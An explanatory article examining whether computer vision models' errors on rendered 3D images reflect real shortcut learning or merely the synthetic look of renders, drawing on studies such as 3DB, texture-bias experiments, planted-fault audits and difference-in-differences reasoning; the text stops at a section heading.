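# Do failures on rendered images show real shortcuts or only the effect of synthetic-looking pictures?

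## What could a failure on a rendered image mean?

Computer vision models are programs that answer questions about images, such as which object a picture shows. Most learn from photographs. To find out where such a model goes wrong, researchers often test it on rendered images, which a computer calculates from a three-dimensional description of a scene. With a renderer, they can turn an object, move a lamp or swap a background without changing anything else, which is hard to do with a camera. But renders look different from photographs, so a wrong answer may be caused by either the researchers' change or the picture's artificial look.

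A table in *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a tool for debugging vision models, illustrates why failures on renders are hard to interpret. The researchers tested ResNet-18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, on renders of sixteen 3D objects in easy poses on a plain white background. It recognised the mug in 13.4% of the renders, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. It also did worse on renders of a bowl (17.5% against 84% on photographs), but better on renders of a lemon (100% against 76%).

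| Object | Renders (%) | Photographs (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatula | 76.1 | 18 | +58.1 |
| Power drill | 87.5 | 40 | +47.5 |
| Baseball | 100 | 66 | +34.0 |
| Tennis ball | 100 | 68 | +32.0 |
| Orange | 98.5 | 72 | +26.5 |
| Lemon | 100 | 76 | +24.0 |
| Drill | 63.3 | 40 | +23.3 |
| Sandal | 88.0 | 66 | +22.0 |
| Banana | 96.8 | 82 | +14.8 |
| Golf ball | 95.0 | 82 | +13.0 |
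| Hammer | 65.6 | 54 | +11.6 |
| Shoe | 59.2 | 82 | −22.8 |
| Mug | 13.4 | 42 | −28.6 |
| Teapot | 47.8 | 80 | −32.2 |
| Pitcher | 7.9 | 52 | −44.1 |
| Bowl | 17.5 | 84 | −66.5 |

Eleven of the sixteen objects score higher as renders than in photographs, and five score lower. On average, the renders score about seven points higher. Leclerc and colleagues describe the rendered scores as reasonable, although the pitcher's is low. These differences are only a rough guide to the rendering gap, meaning the difference in a model's score between rendered images and photographs of the same content, because the content here is not the same. Each rendered score comes from one particular object on white, while the photographs show many different mugs or bowls in kitchens and on tables. The two drills have identical photograph scores but rendered scores 24 points apart, which suggests how much the choice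 of object matters. Four of the five objects that score lower as renders are vessels, and ImageNet has separate classes for cups, buckets and vases, so some of the errors may be confusions between similar classes.

ResNet-18 is an old, weak classifier that correctly labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs, and its scores serve only as an illustration. Newer models' failures on rendered images are ambiguous in the same way. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal language models, which take both images and text, to name the objects that two pictures share. About 45% of the examples were photographs, and the rest came from the game engine Unreal. The models generally did worse on the renders. Ross and colleagues offer two reasons without choosing between them. The renders contained odd things, such as green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck as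 big as a remote control, and may also have differed in kind from the models' training images.

### How a rendered stress test works

A rendered stress test varies chosen properties of a scene in a 3D renderer and records how a trained model's answers change. The tester starts with a mesh, a surface of small flat polygons that gives the object its shape. A material describes how each point of that surface reflects light, so a glazed mug gets a sharp highlight and a cardboard box does not. The tester then places lights and a virtual camera.

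Most photorealistic renderers calculate the picture by ray tracing, which *Photorealistic Rendering and the Ray-Tracing Algorithm*, a chapter of the textbook on the renderer pbrt, sets out step by step. For each point of the image, the renderer follows a line from the camera into the scene until it meets the nearest surface. It then works out how much light reaches that spot. A small lamp of power Φ at distance r delivers, per unit of area,

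Φ cos θ / (4πr²)

to a patch of surface tilted by the angle θ away from the lamp. Light therefore weakens with the square of the distance, and a tilted patch receives less of it. A further line, from the surface to the lamp, establishes whether anything stands in the way. If something does, the lamp contributes nothing and the spot lies in shadow. The material determines how much of the arriving light leaves towards the camera, and that amount sets the brightness and colour of the image point.

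Light also reaches a surface after bouncing off walls, tables and other objects. The total light from every direction can be calculated exactly only in the simplest scenes, so renderers approximate it. Early ray tracers included only light that came directly from lamps or from perfect reflections and refractions.

The software passes the rendered image to the model and stores the model's answer with the settings that produced the image. In 3DB, as Leclerc and colleagues describe it, the user supplies meshes and surroundings and lists the properties to vary. A search procedure picks combinations of settings, the graphics program Blender renders them, and a dashboard shows which settings went with errors. Suppose a classifier recognises an upright mug in 90 of 100 renders and the same mug lying on its side in 50 of 100. The factor effect, the change in score when one scene factor moves from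 one level to another, is then a loss of 40 percentage points.

Only the orientation changed, so it caused the loss in the rendered images. This doesn't establish that a real mug on its side would cause the same loss in photographs.

### Shortcuts, spurious factors and domain shift

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data because of an incidental correlation and fails when that correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the common example of cows. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a model can score well by detecting grass, but it then misses a cow on a beach. Ordinary test images cannot expose such a rule, because they contain the same correlation. The paper demonstrates this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left,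 and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position.

A spurious factor is a property of the scene that should not decide the answer but does. If a model tells waterbirds from landbirds by the background, the background is a spurious factor. Whether a factor is spurious depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) that for a model meant to recognise habitats, the water would be proper evidence and the bird a distraction. They also distinguish a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. For example, Leclerc and colleagues noticed when looking through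 ImageNet's photographs that the coffee mugs usually have coffee in them, but that alone does not prove that the classifier relies on the coffee.

Domain shift is a difference between the images a model learned from and the images it is later given. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on sunny days faces domain shift on the first foggy morning. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), also counts the difference between synthetic and real images as domain shift, mainly in reference to models that train on synthetic images and then fail on real ones. In a rendered stress test the direction is usually the opposite, because the model trained on photographs and is tested on renders.

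Whether a failure on a rendered image shows a shortcut depends on how "shortcut" is defined. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their results, as rules that succeed on data like the training data and fail on data that differ systematically from it. Taken literally, this definition would count almost any failure on a render as a shortcut. Steinmann and colleagues also require that the model rely on an irrelevant feature, which leaves open whether a given failure shows a shortcut.

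### Five explanations of the same wrong answer

The least interesting explanation for a failure is a general rendering gap. Renders differ from photographs in ways unrelated to the object. For example, Hofmeijer and colleagues cite the finding that synthetic images tend to vary less in fine detail. If such differences cause the failure, the model should do worse than on comparable photographs even when a clean render shows the object in the canonical view, the ordinary viewpoint from which people photograph it. The drop should be similar for most objects, and turning the mug should lower performance no more on renders than on photographs. In the 3DB table, the model does better on renders for most objects, which is evidence against a uniform drop. A rendering gap could still lower performance on mugs but not lemons.

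If a model relies on a spurious cue, changing that cue should change its answer even when the object stays the same, and its errors should lean towards the class that normally accompanies the new cue. The cue alone should sometimes trigger the label, as in an example from Geirhos and colleagues where a network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Most importantly, changing the same cue in photographs should have the same effect. For example, a classifier that relies on coffee to recognise mugs should also do worse on photographs of empty mugs.

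A model can also have a coverage failure, where it fails because its training images rarely or never included the condition, not because a cue misled it. For example, few people photograph a teapot from below, so a model may never have learned what one looks like from that angle. Its mistakes should then cluster in rare conditions without favouring any one wrong class. They should also recur in photographs taken from the same angle, and training on more images of that kind should reduce them.

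Sometimes the picture no longer contains the answer. Seen from straight below, a mug and a bowl may both look like plain discs, and in a dark enough scene everything is black. People should then fail too, however long they look, and extra training should not help the model much.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that distinguishes failures caused by an unfamiliar pose from failures caused by missing information. They rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and in unusual rotations, and asked people and models to choose between two names for each, so guessing would score 50%. On the upright objects, four of five vision networks made no mistakes and the fifth made one. On the rotated objects, the best of the five scored 70.1%, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9% and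 the multimodal model Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%.

The pictures therefore still held enough information to choose between two names, which is easier than naming an object unprompted. Ollikka and colleagues had picked nearly half of the rotated views because another network, EfficientNet, misclassified them, which made the test somewhat harder for the networks. Even on the views that EfficientNet got right, the best of the five networks scored only 82%, while people were nearly perfect. The networks' near-perfect scores on upright views also make a general difficulty with renders an unlikely cause, though choosing between two names is so easy that it could hide a modest one.

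The most awkward explanation is a rendering flaw that appears only at some settings of the factor being tested. Leclerc and colleagues note in a footnote that scanning a real object to make a 3D model tends to store its reflections as part of its colour. A mug scanned this way may look fine under lighting like that of the scan, but if the lamp moves, the stored highlight stays where it was and a new one appears somewhere else. A tester who varies the lighting would see the score fall and might conclude that the classifier is sensitive to light. Other defects can also show up only at some settings. *3D-DefectBench* (2026), a study of computer-generated 3D objects, lists baked-in shadows, misplaced textures and missing parts, and a part missing from the back of an object has no effect until the object is turned round.

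A whole simulator can be wrong about one kind of lighting in particular. For example, Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a program to estimate a spacecraft's orientation, using simulated images that lacked the bright highlights, hard shadows and overexposure of real ones. More data and better features cut its rotation error on simulated images from 1.65 to 1.03 radians, but changed its error on real images of a mock-up under a harsh lamp by only 0.05. This model was trained on renders, so the case differs from a stress test of a model trained on photographs.

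If a level-specific flaw causes the failure, the effect should vanish in photographs, and often also with a better mesh, another material or a different renderer. Within a single renderer, such a flaw can look exactly like reliance on a spurious factor, because in both cases the score drops when one setting changes. More than one of the five explanations can also be true at once. For example, a model may fail on the rendered mug both because the scan is poor and because the coffee is missing.

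### What depends on the answer

If the failure is a false alarm, a team that takes the 13.4% at face value might collect and label thousands of new mug photographs to fix a fault that exists only in its scanned mug. That work would not improve the classifier in use.

Dismissing a real shortcut as an artefact is usually worse than the opposite mistake, because the model is then deployed with the fault. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. The scans were not rendered, but a stress test is meant to catch this kind of fault before a model is used on patients.

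Misleading renders can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. *DispBench* (2025) tests how well networks that estimate depth from a pair of images withstand degraded pictures. On real street scenes, the newer of two networks, STTR, was less robust than the older GWCNet-G under every kind of degradation, which did not match the results on a synthetic dataset. The paper concludes that simulators are unfit for such tests. Two networks on one real dataset are weak support for such a broad claim, and Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work on object detectors in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends found in real ones. Still, a developer who chose between these two networks by their synthetic results could have picked the one that was less robust on real streets.

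## What shows that a model follows a shortcut rather than struggling with a hard view?

A classifier that fails on a render of an overturned fire engine may also fail on a photograph of one. If it does, the render's synthetic look is unlikely to be the cause, but this doesn't show that the classifier follows a shortcut. Its training data may have included very few fire engines on their sides, or the camera angle may hide the features that distinguish a fire engine from other lorries.

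### Hard views

Classifiers generally do worse on objects in unusual poses. Abbas and Deny tested 38 classifiers on renders of 17 objects in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022). Every network did worse on the rotated objects than on the same objects within 10° of upright, with drops of 14.5% to 45.5%. Accuracy was lowest at a rotation of 90°.

Much of this seems to come from gaps in the training images. Performance generally dropped least in networks trained on very large image collections. The best network was trained on 300 million images plus artificially rotated and slanted copies, and it beat one trained on 3.6 billion images without such copies.

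Some of the errors were unavoidable. The hammerhead looked like any other shark when its head was hidden, and Abbas and Deny expect that people would misname it too. But the best network also mistook a tank for a shield, and a cannon for a harp or a guillotine, errors a person probably wouldn't make. Shields don't usually appear where tanks do, so that mistake isn't evidence that the network relied on the surroundings.

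Accuracy dropped less on photographs than on renders. Abbas and Deny used pictures that people had taken while walking around real objects, and accuracy averaged 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. The average drop on the renders was 29.5%. These two figures are hard to compare because the photographers probably didn't capture the strangest views.

The two-choice test by Ollikka and colleagues showed that people can recognise most such views if they have enough time. When the picture appeared for only 40 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, people scored 69.8%, close to the five vision networks' average of 67.1%. At 150 milliseconds they scored 88.4%. They scored 90.2% on upright objects even at 40 milliseconds, so the rotated views are hard for people too. But this comparison doesn't show whether a network's error is a coverage failure or a shortcut.

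The networks also tended to fail on the same pictures, while people who saw the pictures briefly tended to fail on different ones. On the rotated views that EfficientNet got wrong, the other five networks averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing, compared with 80.0% on the views it got right. Networks could share mistakes because they rely on the same misleading cue, or because their training images lack the same views. For example, the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, and Ollikka and colleagues suspect that the stretcher's legs look like matches. Rendering the stretcher with its legs hidden would test that idea.

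Other evidence suggests that better training can remove much of the difficulty with viewpoint. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested people and models on picking the odd one out of three pictures, two of one object from different angles and one of another object. On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9% and DINOv2, a large network trained on separate images, scored 28.5%. VGGT, which passes DINOv2's output through further layers trained to predict depth and camera position from several pictures of the same scene, scored 83.0%.

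DINOv2's output must therefore have contained most of the information needed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because VGGT had extra layers and a different training task as well as different images. Bonnen and colleagues also used different methods to work out the two models' choices. Still, a model can do badly across viewpoints simply because its training never required it to connect them.

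### Where the errors go

A shortcut should pull wrong answers towards the class that the cue suggests, whereas a hard picture should scatter them or send them to similar-looking objects. Suppose a classifier misses 40 of 100 mugs rendered in front of a street and calls 25 of them parking meters. Against a blank wall, it misses 20 and calls only one a parking meter. The street added 24 parking-meter answers, which general difficulty with mugs would not explain. The comparison with the blank wall matters because some classifiers default to certain labels when their confidence is low.

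*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to 103 vision-language models. The models had to work out how something looks from another person's position, and their wrong answers were mostly the view from their own position. If they had tried to work out the other view but misread the picture, more of their errors should have been answers easily confused with the correct one.

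Putting the cue back should also bring the correct answer back, and an equally large change to something else should not. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a paper on removing shortcuts, Alavi (2026) compares each edit with a placebo of the same kind, such as swapping one background for another of the same type. This comparison is needed because almost any large edit changes a model's output on images where the model was unusually confident or unsure. For a mug given a new surface pattern, a suitable placebo would be to give it the glaze of another ordinary mug.

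The training data should also contain the correlation, since a model cannot learn a cue that never appeared with the label. However, as Alavi notes, two causal explanations can fit the same training data and disagree about which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. These three kinds of evidence are much stronger together than separately. A flaw in the render could still produce similar evidence, and comparing matched photographs and renders is a better way to check for that.

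### Texture against shape

Leclerc and colleagues covered eight objects, such as a mug and a teapot, with the skins of seven animals, including zebra, snake and elephant. They rendered the 56 combinations in many positions inside one virtual studio and classified the images with ResNet-18. Among images that the model had previously classified correctly, the new skins cut accuracy by 90 to 95%, and the drop was similar for all seven.

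That figure overstates the case a little. The classifier had labelled every image in the comparison correctly before the surface was changed, so the change could only lower the score. The comparison also had no control texture, and a mug in any strange covering might be hard to recognise. The wrong answers are better evidence, because they usually matched the skin more closely than the object. A general rendering gap can't explain this, since the classifier had recognised the same objects in the same renderer. A badly applied skin might make a mug harder to recognise, but it is unlikely to make it look more like an animal.

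The pitcher was an exception, because the classifier most often called it a vase across all the skins. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that vases in the training photographs have so many different patterns that the classifier had to learn their shape. This fits the idea that a model relies on texture only where texture predicts the label, but the explanation was proposed after the result was known and covers only one object.

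The experiment was a 3D version of an older one. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-18, recognise objects by shape or by texture. They first used silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never seen such pictures in training, so the unfamiliar style might have caused the failure, as it might in tests on renders.

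They therefore made "cue-conflict" images, in which a program repaints a photograph of one object in the texture of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. These look more like photographs and contain two possible answers. The score counts only answers that match one of the two:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of such answers, and the network ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%. When the researchers trained the same type of network on images repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, the share rose to 81%. This is good evidence that the network's preference for texture came largely from the training data.

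Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the repainted images favour texture, because the borrowed texture carries colour and fragments of shape and fills the background as well as the object. The people tested answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have nudged them towards shape. The paper also distinguishes preferring texture from relying on it. A model may choose texture when it conflicts with shape, yet manage well without it in an ordinary picture.

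To measure what image models rely on, Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from photographs. ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture. It kept only 28% when the researchers cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small, local shapes. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and a version of ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the original ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape.

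Their method has weaknesses too. By their own measurements, a filter of this kind leaves about half of the fine texture in place, so the 80% does not show that the network could work without it. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds a grid of artificial edges. A network might fail on the shuffled pictures because they look strange, which is the problem Geirhos and colleagues had tried to avoid.

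Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained. They also criticise the shape bias score for using only a ratio, since a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20% right. They built cleaner images of shapes and textures and measured how highly a network ranks the correct label among all its possible answers. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 (0.5 means no preference), compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

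Kim and colleagues measure how well a network can use each kind of information when it appears alone, while the older test measures which kind the network follows when the two conflict. ResNet-50 may well use both about equally and still follow texture when they conflict.

This also limits what we can conclude from the animal skins. They covered only the object, so the complaint about colour applies to them, but not the one about textured backgrounds. ResNet-18 clearly tends to follow an animal's skin over a teapot's shape, but swapping skins cannot show whether it depends on texture to recognise an ordinary teapot.

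### Coffee and clutter

Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 recognised a rendered mug less often when its inside was visible. The angle might have been the reason, because people rarely photograph mugs from above. But the mug was also empty, and mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee. To test whether the contents mattered, the researchers filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and rendered it only from angles that showed the inside.

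The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of these viewpoints. At the other 79.3%, changing the liquid changed the answer at least once while the angle stayed the same, so an unfamiliar angle alone can't explain the result. But an unfamiliar angle could leave the classifier so unsure that any small change alters its answer, and the classifier was unreliable on this mug even in simple renders on a white background. Switches from one wrong answer to another also lower the 20.7% figure, which would tend to fall further if researchers tried more liquids. A control, such as changing the colour of the table, would have shown how much of the instability was specific to the liquid.

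The way the classifier's answers changed with the mug's contents is some evidence of a shortcut. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and with more water or milk its answers moved towards "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". Coffee and the "coffee mug" label are also correlated in the training photographs. "Bucket" makes some sense for a container of water, though "cup" is barely a mistake.

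A rendering flaw remains possible. Clear water bends and reflects light in complicated ways, and if the simulated water looked like grey plastic, the classifier's answers would be weak evidence of how it treats real mugs. Leclerc and colleagues later photographed real objects to check some of their other results, but they varied the objects' position and orientation, not the liquid. The coffee shortcut is therefore likely but unconfirmed. Photographing one real mug filled in turn with coffee, water and milk would be an easy way to test it.

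Their background study is a reason not to assume a shortcut too quickly. They rendered the mug in 408 surroundings, and the classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. If it needed the usual context, it should have done best indoors, where people keep mugs. Clutter, measured by counting edges in the background, explained the results better, since the classifier missed the mug more often against more cluttered backgrounds. Clutter makes a picture harder to classify without suggesting any particular wrong answer.

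Context still seems to have affected some of the errors. The second most common answer was "birdhouse" in front of a pond and "traffic light" in front of a pavement, although neither object was there. These are two chosen examples, but a shortcut would produce this kind of error. Accuracy and the wrong answers a model gives can therefore point to different causes in the same experiment.

Lighting complicates this result because the panoramic photographs used as backgrounds also lit the mug, so each new background changed its highlights and shadows. An open field under an even sky lights a mug softly, while a room with lamps and windows may put several bright patches on it. If the scan reproduced such highlights poorly, the mug would look worst indoors for a reason unrelated to clutter. Rendering the mug under one fixed light in front of every background would separate the effect of clutter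 from that of lighting.

### Models with planted faults

In all of these experiments, nobody knew beforehand what the classifier relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem with a known-answer control, in which they train a model with a deliberate fault and check whether their test finds it. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, uses this control to check an audit that examines several scene factors at once.

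The audit uses analysis of variance, a standard statistical method. The model first answers many generated images, and each answer receives a loss, a number that is higher the worse the answer is. For a factor with L levels and N images in total, the audit then calculates

F = [Σ nₖ(mₖ − m)² / (L − 1)] / [Σ (ℓᵢ − mₖ₍ᵢ₎)² / (N − L)]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, k(i) is that image's level, nₖ is the number of images at level k, mₖ is their average loss, and m is the average loss over all images. The numerator measures how much the average loss differs between levels, and the denominator measures how much the losses vary within a level. If the losses are 1, 2 and 3 for objects on the left and 5, 6 and 7 for objects on the right, F is 24. If position makes no difference, F should be about 1. When the audit tests several factors, it uses a stricter significance threshold, since one of them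 might look important by chance.

Sarkar then classifies a factor as a coverage failure if the model does clearly worse at levels that were rare or absent in training. If a factor that should not matter has a significant F and no such gap, Sarkar classifies it as a shortcut.

In the main test, the model had to name shapes from dSprites, a collection of simple computer-generated squares, ellipses and hearts. In its 30,000 training images, squares always appeared on the left, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the right, and the shapes appeared in only 5 of 40 possible orientations. The model scored 100% on those images and 49.9% on balanced ones. Sarkar then trained it further on 3,000 new images aimed at the two faults, with a penalty described below.

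| Factor | Planted fault | F before repair | F after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | None (the correct answer) | 219.7 | 8.3 |
| Scale | None | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Orientation | Only 5 of 40 in training | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Horizontal position | Matched to shape | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Vertical position | None | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The audit found both planted faults. But scale and vertical position were also significant before the repair, though neither had a planted fault. Small shapes are probably just harder to recognise. Under the audit's rule, scale should count as a shortcut unless it has a coverage gap, but Sarkar doesn't label it. So a significant F shows that a factor affects the loss, whether through a shortcut or a hard view.

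The planted shortcut also had a surprisingly low F of 2.1, and the method may explain why. On balanced images, a model that named shapes purely by horizontal position would be right a third of the time whether the shape was on the left, in the middle or on the right. Its average loss would hardly change with position, so F would stay near 1 even though position decided every answer. Looking at the errors would reveal the shortcut, because the model would label hearts on the left as squares. Sarkar acknowledges that analysing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on combinations of factors.

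The repair only partly worked. Training on the targeted images alone raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. Accuracy reached only 75.1% with an added penalty that pushes the model to represent two images alike when they differ only in the unwanted factor. Training on the same number of new images drawn at random from the balanced collection did better than either, with 82 to 85% accuracy. Knowing the faults helped explain the model's behavior, but using that knowledge was not the best way to improve the model in this case.

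Sensitivity also rose for factors that the penalty did not target. On dSprites, the F for scale rose from 5.8 to 26.3. In a second test, a model outlined objects in generated scenes. The F for background complexity fell from 89.8 to 9.8, but the F for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and the F for light intensity rose from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the model used the capacity that the penalty freed for other irrelevant cues.

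The jump in the F-value for camera angle is probably less alarming than it looks, because F is a ratio and can become very large when little error remains and most of it occurs at one camera angle. By then, the model scored 0.998 out of 1 in the second test. The repaired models had received both new images and the penalty, so the F-values do not show which caused the rise.

Alavi describes another way that removing one shortcut can expose a second. In a simplified mathematical model, each cue adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. Suppose the object contributes 1 point, texture 2 and background 2, and the answer is correct if the total is above zero. With the usual texture and a misleading background, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the answer is correct. If training stops the model from using texture, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the answer is wrong. The model relies on the background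 as much as before, but texture no longer compensates for it. Alavi also found this pattern in image networks with planted cues.

A repaired model therefore needs a new test on every factor. Even then, good results on images without a known shortcut do not prove that the model now uses the right features, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out. It may have switched to another cue that the tests did not vary.

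Sarkar trained and tested the models on the same kind of generated images, so no rendering gap could arise. In one experiment relevant to rendering flaws, Sarkar altered an image generator so that changing an object's drawing style also changed its size by up to 30%. The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1, and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. Someone who had only the faulty generator might have concluded that the model was sensitive to style. Sarkar could see the error by comparing these results with those from a correct generator, which testers who use scanned objects and commercial renderers usually lack.

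## Does comparing renders with renders cancel the rendering gap?

Many rendered stress tests include no photographs. The tester compares ordinary renders with changed ones and expects anything artificial about the pictures to lower both scores equally and so cancel out. Ollikka and colleagues argue that because only the pose of their objects changes, any difference in performance "can only be caused by rotation". Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) reason the same way in *PUG*, a paper on a family of rendered datasets. When a model recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum, they conclude that the background must have caused the failure.

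Both arguments are sound for the renders but, as with the mug on its side, leave open what would happen in photographs.

### Four scores instead of two

The assumption becomes visible if we write the score as a sum:

score = a + g·R + b·F + d·R·F

R is 1 for a render and 0 for a photograph. F is 1 if the tester has changed the factor and 0 if not. So a is the score on ordinary photographs, g is the rendering gap, and b is the factor effect on photographs. The interaction, d, is the amount by which the factor effect on renders differs from that on photographs.

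| | Ordinary | Changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | a | a + b | b |
| Renders | a + g | a + g + b + d | b + d |

Suppose turning a set of objects lowers a classifier's score from 90% to 70% on photographs and from 80% to 50% on renders. Before the objects are turned, the score is 10 points lower on renders than on photographs (g = −10). Turning them lowers the score by 20 points on photographs (b = −20) and by 30 points on renders, which is 10 points more (d = −10).

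The in-render contrast, a factor effect measured entirely on rendered images, is −30 points here. It removes the rendering gap, g, even if the gap varies between objects, as the clean renders in 3DB suggest, provided the same objects appear before and after the change. But the contrast equals b + d, and renders alone are not enough to separate the two. The 30-point drop could be a real weakness (b = −30, d = 0) or purely an effect of the rendering (b = 0, d = −30).

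Subtracting the photographs' change from the renders' change isolates the interaction: (50 − 80) − (70 − 90) = −10. Economists use this method, called difference-in-differences, to study policies, for example by comparing wage changes in states that did and did not raise their minimum wage. Sarkar's audit draws on the statistics of experiments but uses no photographs. Sarkar proposes testing five two-level factors with 8 settings instead of all 32. Using fewer settings relies on interactions being small, so it would be risky in a test meant to measure one.

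The four cells also have to contain comparable images. The average drops that Abbas and Deny measured on renders and on photographs differ by 24.3 points, but this difference can't be treated as the interaction because it includes much more than the effect of rendering. The photographs showed different kinds of object from the renders and probably lacked the strangest views, and the ordinary and unusual photographs came from two separate collections.

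A four-cell comparison needs a lot of images because each cell adds its own noise. With 100 independent images per cell, the 95% interval for the 10-point interaction above would be roughly plus or minus 17 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 would take about 1,100 images per cell. Even a precise result would not show why the photographs' score fell, because the b term combines shortcuts with hard views. To separate the two, the tester has to look at the wrong answers.

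### Points or odds

Whether renders seem to exaggerate the classifier's weakness depends on the scale. Accuracy drops 10 percentage points more on renders than on photographs, which suggests that they do. In log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers, the drops are almost equal. The photographs' score falls from 2.20 to 0.85, a drop of 1.35, and the renders' score falls from 1.39 to 0, a drop of 1.39. The difference of 0.04 means there is almost no interaction on this scale.

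Both calculations are correct, but they are based on different assumptions about how far the score on renders would have fallen if rendering had not changed the factor's effect.

| What the change does equally to both | Expected score on renders (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the same share of correct answers | 62.2 | 50 |
| Removes the same number of points | 60.0 | 50 |
| Divides the odds by the same amount | 50.9 | 50 |
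| Multiplies the errors by the same amount | 40.0 | 50 |

Measured by the relative increase in errors, the change did less harm on renders. The error rate tripled on photographs, from 10% to 30%, and grew 2.5-fold on renders, from 20% to 50%.

Economists face this problem when they estimate a policy's effect by assuming parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed equally without the policy. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), a review of methods for evaluating policies, warns that if the groups start from different averages, the estimate can change in both size and sign depending on the scale on which equal changes are assumed. Renders and photographs start from different averages whenever there is a rendering gap.

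Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, identified essentially three cases in which the choice of scale makes no difference. For images, the first is that renders and photographs have the same distribution of scores at each level of the factor, which leaves no rendering gap to cancel. The second is that the factor doesn't change the scores at all, which leaves no effect to measure. The third is that the images divide into two groups, one fitting the first case and the other fitting the second. A tester who needs the subtraction can rarely count on any of these.

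Roth and Sant'Anna's theorem applies most directly to graded scores, such as the confidence a classifier gives to the correct label. They point out that if each answer is either right or wrong, replacing 0 and 1 with two other numbers changes nothing. The disagreement between points and log-odds arises when the tester transforms the average of many answers.

For graded scores, they also offer a test that can rule out scale-independence. It predicts what share of the treated group (here, the changed renders) would fall in each band of scores if the scale didn't matter. A negative share means that the scale does matter, but passing the test doesn't prove that it's harmless. Suppose that 60% of ordinary photographs and 30% of changed ones get a confidence above 0.9, a drop of 30 points. If only 20% of ordinary renders score that high, the prediction for changed renders is 20 − 30 = −10%. In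 their example, on minimum wages, the test ruled out scale-independence for 2007 to 2015 but not for 2010 to 2015.

Some results don't depend on the scale. If renders start at least as high as photographs and end lower, their drop is larger on every scale that keeps scores in order. For example, a fall from 92% to 50% covers the whole range of a fall from 90% to 70%. More generally, *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, for psychology experiments, that some rescaling can remove an interaction if and only if its lines don't cross on a graph. The lines in the worked example don't cross, so some rescaling would remove its interaction.

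When the choice of scale matters, Roth and Sant'Anna suggest justifying it with knowledge of the subject. A little such knowledge exists for vision models. Abbas and Deny found that when they both rotated and shrank an object, most networks' accuracy was close to the product of their accuracies under each change alone. This favours comparing shares of correct answers, as in the table's first row. But both changes were made inside a renderer, and a synthetic look may not combine with a rotation in the same way.

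Without better evidence, a tester should report the drop in both percentage points and log-odds. Ollikka and colleagues, who acknowledge that accuracy is a non-linear measure, did something similar by repeating their statistical tests with z-scores, which, like log-odds, stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Their conclusions did not change, which is unsurprising given that accuracy fell from 99.6% to 67.1%. A tester who only wants to know how many more real photographs the model will get wrong can use the drop on the photographs themselves, which is 20 points in the example.

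### Floors and ceilings

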